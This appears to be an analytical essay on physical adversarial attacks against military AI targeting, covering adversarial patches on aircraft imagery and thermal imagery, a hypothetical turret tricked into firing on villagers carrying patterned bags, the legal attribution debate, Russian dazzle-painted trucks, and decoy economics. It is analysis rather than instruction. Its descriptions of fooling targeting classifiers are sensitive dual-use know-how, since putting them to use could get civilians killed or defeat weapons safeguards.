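Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed sheets on car roofs and on the ground around cars, then filmed them from above. The detector's confidence in detecting a car fell by between 25% and 80% on average, depending on the car, the light and the position of the sheets. Sheets around the car had worked best in computer tests, but outdoors they lowered confidence by only 25% for a white car in sunlight, while a sheet on its roof lowered it by just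 over 70%. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, present the same field measurements, taken from about 40 and 60 metres up. They suggest that a roof pattern stays visible as the car moves, whereas small placement errors spoil the effect of sheets on the ground.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set stricter conditions by limiting their roof patterns to colours their printer could produce and a size that would fit on a flat panel. In simulation, they tested a pattern against a program that labels each pixel as vehicle or background. When the camera looked almost straight down, the pattern succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in less than 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees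 off the vertical. Against four object detectors, the success rate was 3% to 7%, and an ordinary decal of the same size would account for at least half of that.

They then printed the pattern and photographed it on two toy cars, at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. All 21 attempts within that range failed, and the pattern worked only once, in a closer shot. 21 attempts are too few to rule out the 12% success rate that the simulation had predicted. Even a pattern that worked 13% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about one such trial out of twenty.

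Another of their experiments helps explain why such patterns are weak from the air. With no limits on colour, a pattern fitted to a single picture erased 47% of the vehicle pixels it did not cover. A pattern that had to work for every vehicle, height and position erased only 6.5%. The weaker result is more realistic, because an opponent rarely knows exactly how a weapon will view an object.

Patterns work much better at ground level and close range. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 36 insulating squares inside a coat, which showed up as cold patches on a thermal camera. Outdoors, at 3 to 7 metres, the detector missed the wearer in 77% of images, compared with 23% when the squares were in random positions and 8% for an ordinary coat. The effect weakened above about 30°C, when the squares approached body temperature.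 Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, reported 93% success in physical trials with wearable cold patches. Designing the pattern required the detector's scores, but not access to its inner workings.

Even a 77% success rate gives a soldier limited protection from a camera that keeps taking images. Zhu and colleagues sampled three images a second. If each image were an independent trial, the wearer would have about a 21% chance of escaping detection in all six images over two seconds. The real chance is probably higher, because successive images are similar.

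There is less evidence that physical objects can create false targets. *SABER* (2025) describes a specially coloured object that made a driving detector report a second car when the researchers placed it near a vehicle. A plain grey object of the same shape did not, but this was only a demonstration, and the paper gives no success rate. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) lists many false alarms among the effects of its patterns on software that finds objects in radar images.

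Printing alone can stop a pattern from fooling a detector. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers printed a digital pattern as a sticker and put it on a cup, but the detector still detected the cup with a confidence of 1.0. They succeeded in hiding the cup when they developed the pattern in the physical setting instead of on a computer. To do the same, an opponent would need a copy of the weapon's detector, or something close to it.

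Printed patterns are therefore a greater threat to a gun that watches a street from close by than to a drone high above it.

### Marked bags at a market

Kwik imagines an automatic gun turret guarding a perimeter near a village. The opponent prints a pattern on ordinary-looking bags and hands them out at the market. The turret's classifier labels the bags as rifles, and the turret fires on the villagers who carry them.

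Kwik retold the story in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), with turtle figurines in an occupied town. The occupier's sentry guns, which had never before mistaken villagers for soldiers, kill dozens of people on their way home. Public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw all the guns, and investigators learn only weeks later that the turtles had caused the error. The opponent has used 3D-printed turtles to disable an expensive weapon and turn the population against the occupier.

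No such attack is known to have happened, and it would be harder than the story makes it seem. The opponent would need the turret's classifier or a similar one, perhaps from a captured weapon. The turtle was rigid and in plain view, but a bag folds, swings and can be hidden behind an arm. The pattern would also have to make the classifier label the bag "rifle" or something close to it, at the turret's usual distance and with a score above the turret's confidence threshold.

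But an opponent who uses bags to create false targets can tolerate a high failure rate, whereas a soldier who relies on a pattern to hide needs it to work nearly all the time. If the opponent hands out 300 bags and only one in fifty ever triggers the turret, the turret still fires on six people.

The outcome also depends on the turret's rules for firing. If it fires on anyone who appears to carry a rifle, the bag is enough to make it fire. If it also requires the person to raise the weapon or cross a marked boundary, most shoppers would be safe. Requiring several sightings from different angles would filter out a pattern that works only from one side, but not one that works from as many angles as the turtle's. A higher confidence threshold may not help much, because an opponent can design a pattern to produce a high score.

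Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable person would have doubts. That rule is also hard to apply here. A person looking at the scene would see a woman with a shopping bag and have no reason to shoot, but the turret has only a high score for "rifle", which doesn't indicate any doubt.

### When the opponent becomes the attacker

The turret belongs to the deployer, but the opponent caused it to fire. The law's strictest duties apply to whichever side is the attacker. If the bags are a countermeasure rather than an attack, the opponent must still take constant care to spare civilians, but need not weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

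Kwik bases the answer on what the opponent wanted and could foresee. Boothby asks instead whether the defender is "taking over directional control of the munition" to use it as his own weapon. If not, the defender has only made a "parry", and the side that fired remains the attacker. The two approaches compare as follows:

| Error the opponent wants | Is the opponent the attacker, according to Kwik? | Result of Boothby's distinction |
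|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes, because violence is the purpose | The opponent chose the target and is the attacker |
| The weapon fires on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful | The opponent chose the target and is the attacker |
| The weapon fires on anything except the real target | Yes, if the opponent can foresee death, injury or damage | A parry, so the deployer remains the attacker |
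| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is | Usually a parry |

Marking the bags counts as an attack on civilians under either approach. Kwik concludes that the opponent breaks the ban on making civilians the object of attack, and may be guilty of a war crime, even though the deployer's turret fired the shots.

An opponent may lawfully try to make a weapon fire on the deployer's tanks, but the opponent must then take the precautions required of an attacker. If civilians often walk past those tanks, for example, the opponent may have to wait until few civilians are nearby.

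Kwik and Boothby disagree about cases where the opponent doesn't care what the weapon hits. Suppose the opponent hangs patterned banners on buildings so that a drone wastes its munitions on them. This might endanger nobody in an empty industrial area, but in a city the opponent can expect some of the buildings to be homes. For Kwik, that expectation is enough to make the opponent the attacker, even if it would have been equally happy for the drone to hit a tree. On Boothby's view, the opponent has only defended itself against the drone's attack. The Oslo Manual is closer to Boothby here because it emphasizes intent.

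Foreseeability also depends on timing. An opponent who poisons the training data of a weapon that won't be used until next month may not know where the weapon will be or who will be nearby. Kwik considers such harm too abstract for the opponent to assess proportionality. A backdoor is the method most likely to count as an attack, because the opponent controls when and where the error occurs.

The same reasoning applies to a general loss of accuracy. Kwik gives the example of a weapon that protects convoys from ambush by firing on people. An opponent that makes the weapon less accurate specifically in towns can expect civilian deaths and probably has to take the precautions required of an attacker. If the opponent cannot tell when or where the errors will occur, Kwik's conclusion is close to Boothby's.

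Kwik goes further than Boothby because people often cannot notice these patterns. Even a careful deployer may have no chance to detect the deception before the weapon fires, while the opponent at least knows that the pattern exists. If all the attacker's duties stayed with the deployer, nobody would be able to carry them out.

Under this rule, a deployer could benefit from fielding a weapon that is easy to fool. The easier the weapon is to fool, the more foreseeable it becomes that any deception will cause civilian deaths, and the heavier the opponent's legal burden becomes. Kwik partly answers this problem by insisting that, whatever the opponent does, the deployer must keep monitoring its weapons and intervene when they unexpectedly endanger civilians.

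Both approaches also depend on what the opponent was thinking, which Boothby admits is hard to establish. Kwik would infer it from the technical evidence. A pattern that produces exactly the label "rifle", on bags given only to shoppers, is unlikely to be an accident. But usually only the deployer, which has an interest in blaming the opponent, can examine the weapon.

### Human control and the duty to field reliable weapons

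An operator watching ordinary video of the market would probably have stopped the turret. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, see human control as a "fail-safe" for this reason. The title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made a classifier label them as ostriches, an error no person would make.

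They also explain why deception makes human control harder to exercise. The weakness is inherent in deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition, so developers can't easily fix it. Athalye and colleagues had already shown that randomly altering the incoming picture does not protect a classifier, because an opponent can design a pattern that works despite those alterations. In 2026, Hu and colleagues found that defences that try to restore the original picture had difficulty removing the team's cold patches.

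An operator also needs to know why the software chose a target, and an opponent can corrupt that explanation. In one experiment that Amoroso and colleagues describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still identified the truck, but gave the cloudy sky behind it as the only reason. An operator who saw this explanation might reject a correct identification. It would be worse if a convincing explanation led an operator to approve a false target.

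Interference by an opponent can also make a weapon less predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a weapon can meet this standard in normal use and abruptly fail it when an opponent interferes. They conclude that states should take a precautionary approach and require a high level of human control.

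Another response is that the deployer should not have fielded a weapon so easy to fool, and should field only weapons that it can show to be reliable. Kwik raises this argument and cites Boothby's view that the deployer must do everything feasible to protect its weapons against known kinds of interference that would make them indiscriminate. Kwik compares a fooled weapon to a tank crew that obeys an obviously false radio order to attack its own side. Most people would blame the crew rather than the enemy who sent the order.

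The comparison works less well when the deception is invisible. Reliability is also hard to prove against an opponent who can design a new pattern after the tests are over. A test can show that known patterns fail against a particular detector at particular distances and angles. The results of Shrestha and colleagues changed so much with height and viewing angle that a deployer could not safely apply them to other conditions. A narrow use, such as a turret covering a fenced area where no civilians go, is easier to justify than the same turret beside a market.

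Kwik accepts that a deployer is responsible only for deceptions that it could foresee and identify. A deployer may be unable to identify the deceptive pattern on a particular bag. But the general method has been foreseeable since the toy turtle was classified as a rifle, so a deployer that lets a turret fire near a market based on what people appear to be carrying has accepted a known risk.

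## Striped trucks in Ukraine: making a target unrecognisable

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in bold black-and-white paint spread on social media. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* dates an early report of a painted KamAZ truck to 30 May. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two designs on KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks. One has broad, zebra-like stripes, and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

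Russian military bloggers described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance software of Ukrainian attack drones, and outside specialists mostly agree. Painting the trucks this way is a lawful ruse, like any other camouflage. Whoever painted them presumably wanted the software to fail to recognise the trucks, which would be a false negative, whereas the toy turtle caused a false positive.

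### The drones on the supply roads

By then Ukraine had been using cheap fixed-wing drones for months to attack Russian supply lines far behind the front. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, the National Guard formation that developed the tactic. The officer explained that supplies near the front travel in backpacks and cars. Farther back they travel in trucks, fuel tankers and trains, so each hit destroys more, and Russia cannot defend every road across an area 300 kilometres deep. Azov's units modified the engines and radio links of drones that normally have a range of about 50 kilometres, in some cases adding Starlink satellite terminals, so that they could reach 250 kilometres.

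One of these drones is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. A Russian blogger cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) wrote that it usually flies along the roads at about 200 metres and approaches almost silently. An open-source research project counted more than 60 burnt trucks on two highways in three weeks of May, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). The campaign grew over the summer. A defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

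The Azov officer said the software helps with navigation, identifies targets and steers the drone in the last part of its flight. It could carry out an entire attack without an operator, but Azov's policy is that a person decides whether to strike. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that a human always authorises the strike. In the usual sequence, the software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone dives by itself. One person can therefore oversee several drones.

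An operator who looks closely at the video will recognise a striped truck. But an operator with several drones in the air depends on software to flag which video to check, and may miss a truck that the software doesn't flag. Newdick thinks the paint is meant for this search phase, and sees little value in it where a Ukrainian is likely to be watching, because the stripes are far more conspicuous than plain green.

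### Why a conspicuous truck can be hard to classify

A person who has never seen a striped truck still recognises it from its cab, wheels and place on the road. A classifier relies only on associations it formed in training, which may involve colours, patterns, textures or gradients, Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL. For Russian vehicles, forest-green paint and the invasion force's "Z" marking would be obvious cues. White stripes cover much of the green and add hard edges where the training pictures had smooth panels. They may also break up the line between the cab and the cargo bed.

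Todd Humphreys, the University of Texas engineer whose group carried out the White Sands spoofing test, said the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. An ordinary classifier has no category for unfamiliar objects and divides its scores among the categories it was trained on, so a striped truck may get a weak score for "truck" or a strong one for something else. In either case, the drone flies on. A designer could add a separate check that sends unfamiliar objects to the operator, but on a busy road the operator would then have to do much of the work the software was supposed to save.

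Some of the weakness is deliberate. De Cubber pointed out that developers must keep military classifiers narrow, so that one trained to find military buses does not also pick out school buses. Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use. A classifier that accepted anything roughly truck-shaped would recognise the striped KamAZ, but it would also accept civilian grain lorries.

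The paint takes its nickname, "dazzle", from a scheme the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 for ships under threat from German submarines. The ships remained visible, but their contrasting shapes made it harder for an officer at a periscope to judge range, speed and course, and so to aim a torpedo. The stripes on the trucks are supposed to interfere with recognition instead.

Russia set a closer precedent in 2023, when it laid car tyres across the wings of its parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft from above when tyres cover its wings.

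A soldier can paint stripes on a truck without a model or the mathematics behind the turtle, and the unfamiliar paint might confuse several different classifiers at once. But the soldier doesn't know how far the paint has lowered their scores, or whether it has lowered them at all. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a way to compute camouflage against a detector while also keeping the vehicle inconspicuous to people, but the method only edits digital pictures.

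Russia seems to have designed the stripes without access to the Hornet's software. It had captured and dismantled a Hornet by May, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. There is no public sign that anyone used the Hornet's classifier to calculate the stripe pattern.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

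The clearest test of this kind of failure involved people rather than trucks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to warn an infantry squad when somebody approached. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

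A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the test to Scharre, could hear them giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it.

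The Marines had no access to the software and computed nothing. The test is a useful comparison because the Marines and the sensor were the same as in the training week, while the way the Marines moved and what they held in front of them changed. The system had been trained to recognise people walking, and people rolling across the ground or shuffling along under a box did not match that training. Scharre calls this mismatch between training and use distributional shift.

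But eight people on one day is a small trial, and Scharre warned that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023, let alone since. The test also differs from the situation in Ukraine. A somersaulting Marine changes both outline and movement, whereas a painted KamAZ keeps its length, shadow, wheels and way of driving. The DARPA system had data from only six days with one squad, while Ukrainian developers can draw on years of combat video. The test proves that an opponent can cause this failure cheaply and without expertise, but it does not measure how often stripes cause it.

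### What specialists expect of the paint

Humphreys thinks the stripes may work better than many people realise, but not for long. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles. Russia could then change the design, and they would have to retrain it again.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, doubts that the paint matters much if the drone relies mainly on heat. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, Marijan notes that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both ordinary and thermal cameras, and that stripes do not change how a truck looks in infrared. Newdick makes a similar point, especially about longer infrared wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, is less definite, saying the result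 depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the software combines the two kinds of image, and whether the crews add thermal camouflage or the paint itself reduces the heat signature.

Whether the paint works could depend on how the software combines its sensors. If a drone flags an object when either its ordinary or its thermal camera recognises a truck, the paint fails as long as the engine is warm. If both cameras have to agree, an opponent can block recognition at either one, so a disguise that defeats only the ordinary camera is enough. Designers have a good reason to require agreement, because it reduces false positives on roads with civilian traffic. How the Hornet handles this is not public; Rozouvan mentions only an AI-enabled optical tracking system.

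Several Russian bloggers were scornful. One channel, Two Majors, wrote that the paint could help only "if the Kamaz is driving in a herd of zebras". Charter 97 reports that the channel cited an experiment with Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, all general-purpose AI services, which identified the truck and recognised that it had been camouflaged. This shows that stripes do not defeat all machine vision, but it is weak evidence about the Hornet, which has to pick out a small moving shape from a couple of hundred metres up, using a computer cheap enough to lose on every flight. The channel also asserted that the Hornet's simpler software could identify the trucks, but gave no test results.

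Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, was just as dismissive. He promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He was speaking on Ukrainian army television on 3 June, only days after the first photographs, and gave no figures. If he had noticed drones missing striped trucks, he would probably not have said so there.

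### No public measurement

By early December 2026, neither Russia nor Ukraine had published any measurement of the paint's effect. The closest thing to one is the Azov officer's statement to Altman in June that Russia had no effective way to protect its supply trucks. The officer was talking about nets and roadside guards with shotguns as well as paint, and added that Russia might find an answer within a month or so.

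Videos of burning striped trucks would not show how well the paint works either. They prove only that it sometimes fails, which nobody disputes. A truck that the software overlooked leaves no video, or one that nobody has a reason to watch. A fair measurement would need the number of striped and plain trucks that passed under the same type of drone on the same roads, and the share of each that the software flagged. Ukraine could compile these figures by having people review stored footage, but it would have good reason to keep them secret.

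Even a partial effect could be worth the price of the paint. A Ukrainian system that analyses drone video detects about 70% of enemy targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Suppose a drone's software flags a plain truck 70% of the time and stripes halve that rate (a guess for illustration). The truck's chance of getting past two drones then rises from 9% to 42%, and past five drones from 0.2% to 12%. These figures assume that each drone's result is independent. If all the drones carry the same classifier, a truck that fools one will probably fool the next, and the paint protects it better than the calculation suggests.

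Ukraine has not announced that it has retrained any drone on striped trucks either. The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia was constantly testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but would not discuss specifics. Retraining is still likely, because Ukraine has built much of what is needed for it.

### Disguise, data and retraining

When a new paint pattern appears, drones film the trucks, but the software does not recognise them at first. People find the trucks in the footage and label them. Developers add those pictures to the training set, train a new version of the software, test it on footage it has not seen, and load it onto the drones. Recognition improves until the other side changes the paint.

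Collecting pictures is usually the slow part, and Ukraine is unusually well equipped for it. Its Avengers Labs platform offers developers five million frames of battlefield footage, and the collection keeps growing. A separate service, the Brave1 Dataroom, lets companies train and test their models on combat data. More than 100 firms use it (ArmyInform, *Over 100 Ukrainian defence-tech firms use Brave1 Dataroom to train AI*, 2026), and their work includes identifying hidden troops and equipment. Resilience Media mentions footage of a camouflaged launcher and a "turtle tank", a tank under an improvised metal shell, so the training material already includes disguised vehicles. Updating the Hornet may take longer, because its American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, wrote the targeting software and might have to supply the update.

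Suppose the developers need 3,000 useful pictures, the drones supply 100 a day, and labelling, training, testing and loading take another 10 days. The disguise then lasts 40 days. If Russia repaints every 60 days, its trucks are disguised two-thirds of the time; if it repaints every 180 days, they are disguised only 22% of the time. The more trucks Russia paints, the faster Ukraine collects training pictures. If Russia painted only a few and the drones supplied 20 pictures a day, the disguise would last 160 days, but most of the fleet would be unprotected.

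Developers can also train the classifier on paint schemes that nobody has used yet, by putting artificial stripes, swirls and blotches on computer models of trucks. Training on thousands of these designs pushes the classifier to rely on shape instead of colour. Newdick notes that developers can train such software quickly in a digital environment, but is unsure how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. Moore had worried that programmers could spend inordinate effort on one disguise and gain very little once the next appeared. If training on artificial designs works well, repainting will no longer be enough, and Russia would have to change the truck's outline with frames, netting or false panels. These cost more than paint and are awkward on a moving vehicle.

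Russia's biggest handicap is that it cannot tell which disguises worked, while Ukraine can check by replaying its own footage. Capturing a Hornet with working software would remove much of Ukraine's advantage. The Azov officer said that Ukraine already had "countermeasures for their countermeasures", and thought that any equipment could become obsolete within three months.

Stripes may even make a truck easier to find. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested computer-generated patches on vehicles seen from above and found that most of the patches were easier for software to detect than the vehicles themselves. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train its drones to look for dazzle paint, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

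That shortcut would be risky on a road that civilians also use. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A bakery van with bold stripes would then be in more danger than before the striped trucks appeared. If stripes alone attracted drones, Russian soldiers could also easily turn wrecks into decoys by painting stripes on them.

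## Mannequins, mock aircraft and unarmed drones: drawing fire onto decoys

A decoy gives a weapon a false target, so that its user wastes a munition on rubber, plywood or foam, whereas the paint Russia put on its trucks was meant to make software miss them. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys in large numbers, on the ground and in the air. Most documented decoys were meant to fool people watching a screen, and there is much less evidence that decoys fool targeting software.

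### Dummies on the ground

In January 2026, a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, flew about 200 kilometres past the front line and hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at an air base near Kropyvnytskyi, in central Ukraine. Some Russians cheered the strike, but the drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and Rubicon conceded that the aircraft was a fake, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16*. The drone was a BM-35 with a first-person video feed, so the dummy probably deceived a human operator rather than a program.

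Euromaidan Press gives no price for the dummy. Some Ukrainian units build crude decoys out of junk, small workshops make better ones, and foreign firms sell convincing inflatables. The United States has also supplied real F-16s that can no longer fly. Ukraine uses them for training but could also use them as decoys. Only small details, such as the antennae on the nose, distinguish them from working jets.

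Ukraine's dummy Patriots may have deceived more people. In May 2025, Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five of the US-made air defence systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, take the mismatch as a sign that the decoys work. Exaggeration, or counting one launcher as a whole system, could also explain some of the mismatch.

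Ukrainian units make the dummies from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and after a strike soldiers attend to the wreckage as if the equipment had been real. Crews of the real batteries transmit as little as possible, so a silent dummy does not stand out.

The dummies don't have to be perfect, because jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones with poor video. From a kilometre away, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 1,150 metres across, so each pixel covers 60 centimetres and a ten-metre launcher is about 17 pixels long. At that scale, neither a person nor a classifier can tell a wooden missile canister from a steel one. A closer look may expose the dummy, but the two officers argue that by then it has served its purpose, because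 the real unit has already fired or moved.

Russia uses dummies in a similar way. In a case reported on 2 December 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher that the Russians had left in plain view. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* explains that Russian forces put such dummies near working weapons that they hide much better. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews look for the source and may find the dummy first. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described another case in which the Russians disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby.

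These decoys were meant to fool human operators, but the operators recognised the launcher as a dummy. The tactic carries a risk, because a crew that spots a dummy also has a good idea of where to look for the real weapon.

Of these decoys, only the mannequins seem intended to fool software. In November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of dummies in military gear at improvised positions along roads in occupied territory. They imitated mobile fire teams, the small air defence crews that Russia had posted to protect its supply roads. *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (Militarnyi, 2026) quotes the channel's analysts as calling this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones", which is a guess about Russia's intention. The article does not give the mannequins' price. It also reports no drone attacking one, so it is unknown whether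 they have deceived any program or person. They could still be useful without drawing fire if Ukrainian planners send drones around roads that look defended.

### Unarmed drones on the radar screen

Russia's airborne decoys are far more numerous. In late 2022, according to an anonymous source in the Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, Russia planned to launch armed Shahed drones together with dozens of unarmed ones, so that defenders would not know which were dangerous. The article's title was Russia's code name for the plan. By November 2024, a factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. An armed drone cost an estimated $50,000, while *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the price of a decoy below $10,000.

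Two common types are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. Such materials reflect little radar energy, so both drones carry a Luneburg lens. This is a ball whose refractive index falls from √2 at the centre to 1 at the surface, which makes it focus an incoming radar beam onto a single point on the far side. A metal cap there reflects the beam, and the lens sends it back the way it came. The ideal echo is equivalent to a reflecting area of

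σ = 4π³*R*⁴ / λ²

where *R* is the radius of the ball and λ is the wavelength of the radar. For a ball 20 centimetres across and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, σ is about 14 square metres, as much as a metal sphere more than four metres wide would give. A designer can therefore choose a small lens that makes a foam drone look about as large as a Shahed.

The crews know that many of the drones are unarmed but can't tell which ones, and the radar measures a real echo, so this is arguably not deception in the usual sense. Yurii Ihnat, the spokesman of the Ukrainian Air Force, told the Associated Press that each drone was "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. Ukraine therefore had to jam or shoot at all of them. A program that relied on the same radar data would have the same problem.

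The share of decoys seems to have fallen since November 2024, when it was more than half. Ihnat put it at 50% in February 2025 (Romanenko 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). President Zelenskyy said that nearly half of the 810 drones launched in one night in September 2025 were decoys (Tyshchenko 2025, *Zelenskyy*). By October, Ihnat's figure was 40% (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). The Konrad Adenauer Foundation counted 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026. About 37% were not Shahed-type, and most of those were decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35% to 40% for large attacks in 2026.

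Decoys also distort the statistics on air defence, making the defences look better than they are. In December 2025, about 17% of all the Shahed-type drones Russia launched hit something, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Counting only the armed drones, the figure was 28%.

Even if crews could identify the decoys, they could not safely ignore them. Ihnat warned that a Gerbera may carry explosives. Other decoys carry a live camera, which shows Russia where the air defences are just before they shoot the drone down.

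### When most of the detections are decoys

Decoys can be useful even if they fool software only some of the time. Suppose a drone's software examines 20 real launchers and 80 decoys that look like them. If it flags 90% of the real launchers (18) and 60% of the decoys (48), only 18 of the 66 flagged objects, or about 27%, are real.

Finding nine out of ten real launchers sounds impressive, but picking objects at random would already give 20% real ones. The general formula is

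real share of flagged objects = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the share of all objects that are real, *s* is the fraction of real ones that the software flags, and *f* is the fraction of decoys that it flags. Developers can improve *s* and *f*, but the opponent controls *r*. If it doubles the number of decoys to 160, the real share of flagged objects drops to 16%.

Now suppose the deployer attacks every flagged object with a $6,000 drone, the reported price of a Hornet, and every attack hits. The table also shows the results if the deployer adds a $1,000 thermal camera to each drone and attacks only objects that both cameras identify as launchers. The thermal camera confirms 90% of the real launchers that the first camera flagged. It also confirms 10% of the decoys if they are cold, but 80% if they contain heaters.

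| Situation | Real launchers hit | Decoys hit | Real share of hits | Cost per real launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, one camera | 18 | 0 | 100% | $6,000 |
| Cold decoys, one camera | 18 | 48 | 27% | $22,000 |
| Cold decoys, thermal camera added | 16.2 | 4.8 | 77% | $9,100 |
| Heated decoys, thermal camera added | 16.2 | 38.4 | 30% | $23,600 |

The second camera cuts the cost per launcher by more than half when the decoys are cold, but the deployer gives up about two real targets. If the decoys are heated, adding the camera makes the attack slightly more expensive.

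Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that Russia has imported inflatable aircraft, tanks, air defence systems and artillery worth about €110 million, mostly from China. The figure comes from customs data, which listed the goods under a code for plastic sheeting. Brüggmann writes that such inflatables can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar. A deployer would get more from a sensor that measures something the decoy cannot copy. An inflatable launcher can hold a heater, but it can't fire a missile or leave deep ruts in a field, so watching an object for a while may reveal more than a second picture of it.

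In the example with one camera, the opponent's 80 decoys absorb 48 drones worth $288,000. They pay for themselves if each costs less than $3,600, even before counting the launchers they save. They can save many launchers if the deployer is short of munitions. With only 30 drones and 66 flagged objects, the deployer would hit about 8 real launchers instead of 18. A human operator could reject some of the decoys first, but checking them takes attention, which may also be scarce.

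### The price of shooting down a fake

When a drone attacks a dummy launcher, the false positive wastes a munition. Air defence crews have more to fear from false negatives, because ignoring an armed Shahed may mean losing a power station. They therefore shoot at everything, and which side gains depends on the price of each shot.

A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to Maurin. If Ukraine fired a $1 million missile at each of 40 decoys, it would spend $40 million to destroy foam and wood worth at most $400,000. Ukraine has therefore built cheap interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500. Shooting down all 40 decoys with one Sting each would cost $100,000. Even if each kill took three Stings, Ukraine would spend $7,500 to destroy a $10,000 decoy, not counting the radars and crews.

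Ukraine began using interceptors on a large scale in 2026. By May, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that the new Geran-4 is roughly three times as fast as the older propeller-driven model. The share of drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July.

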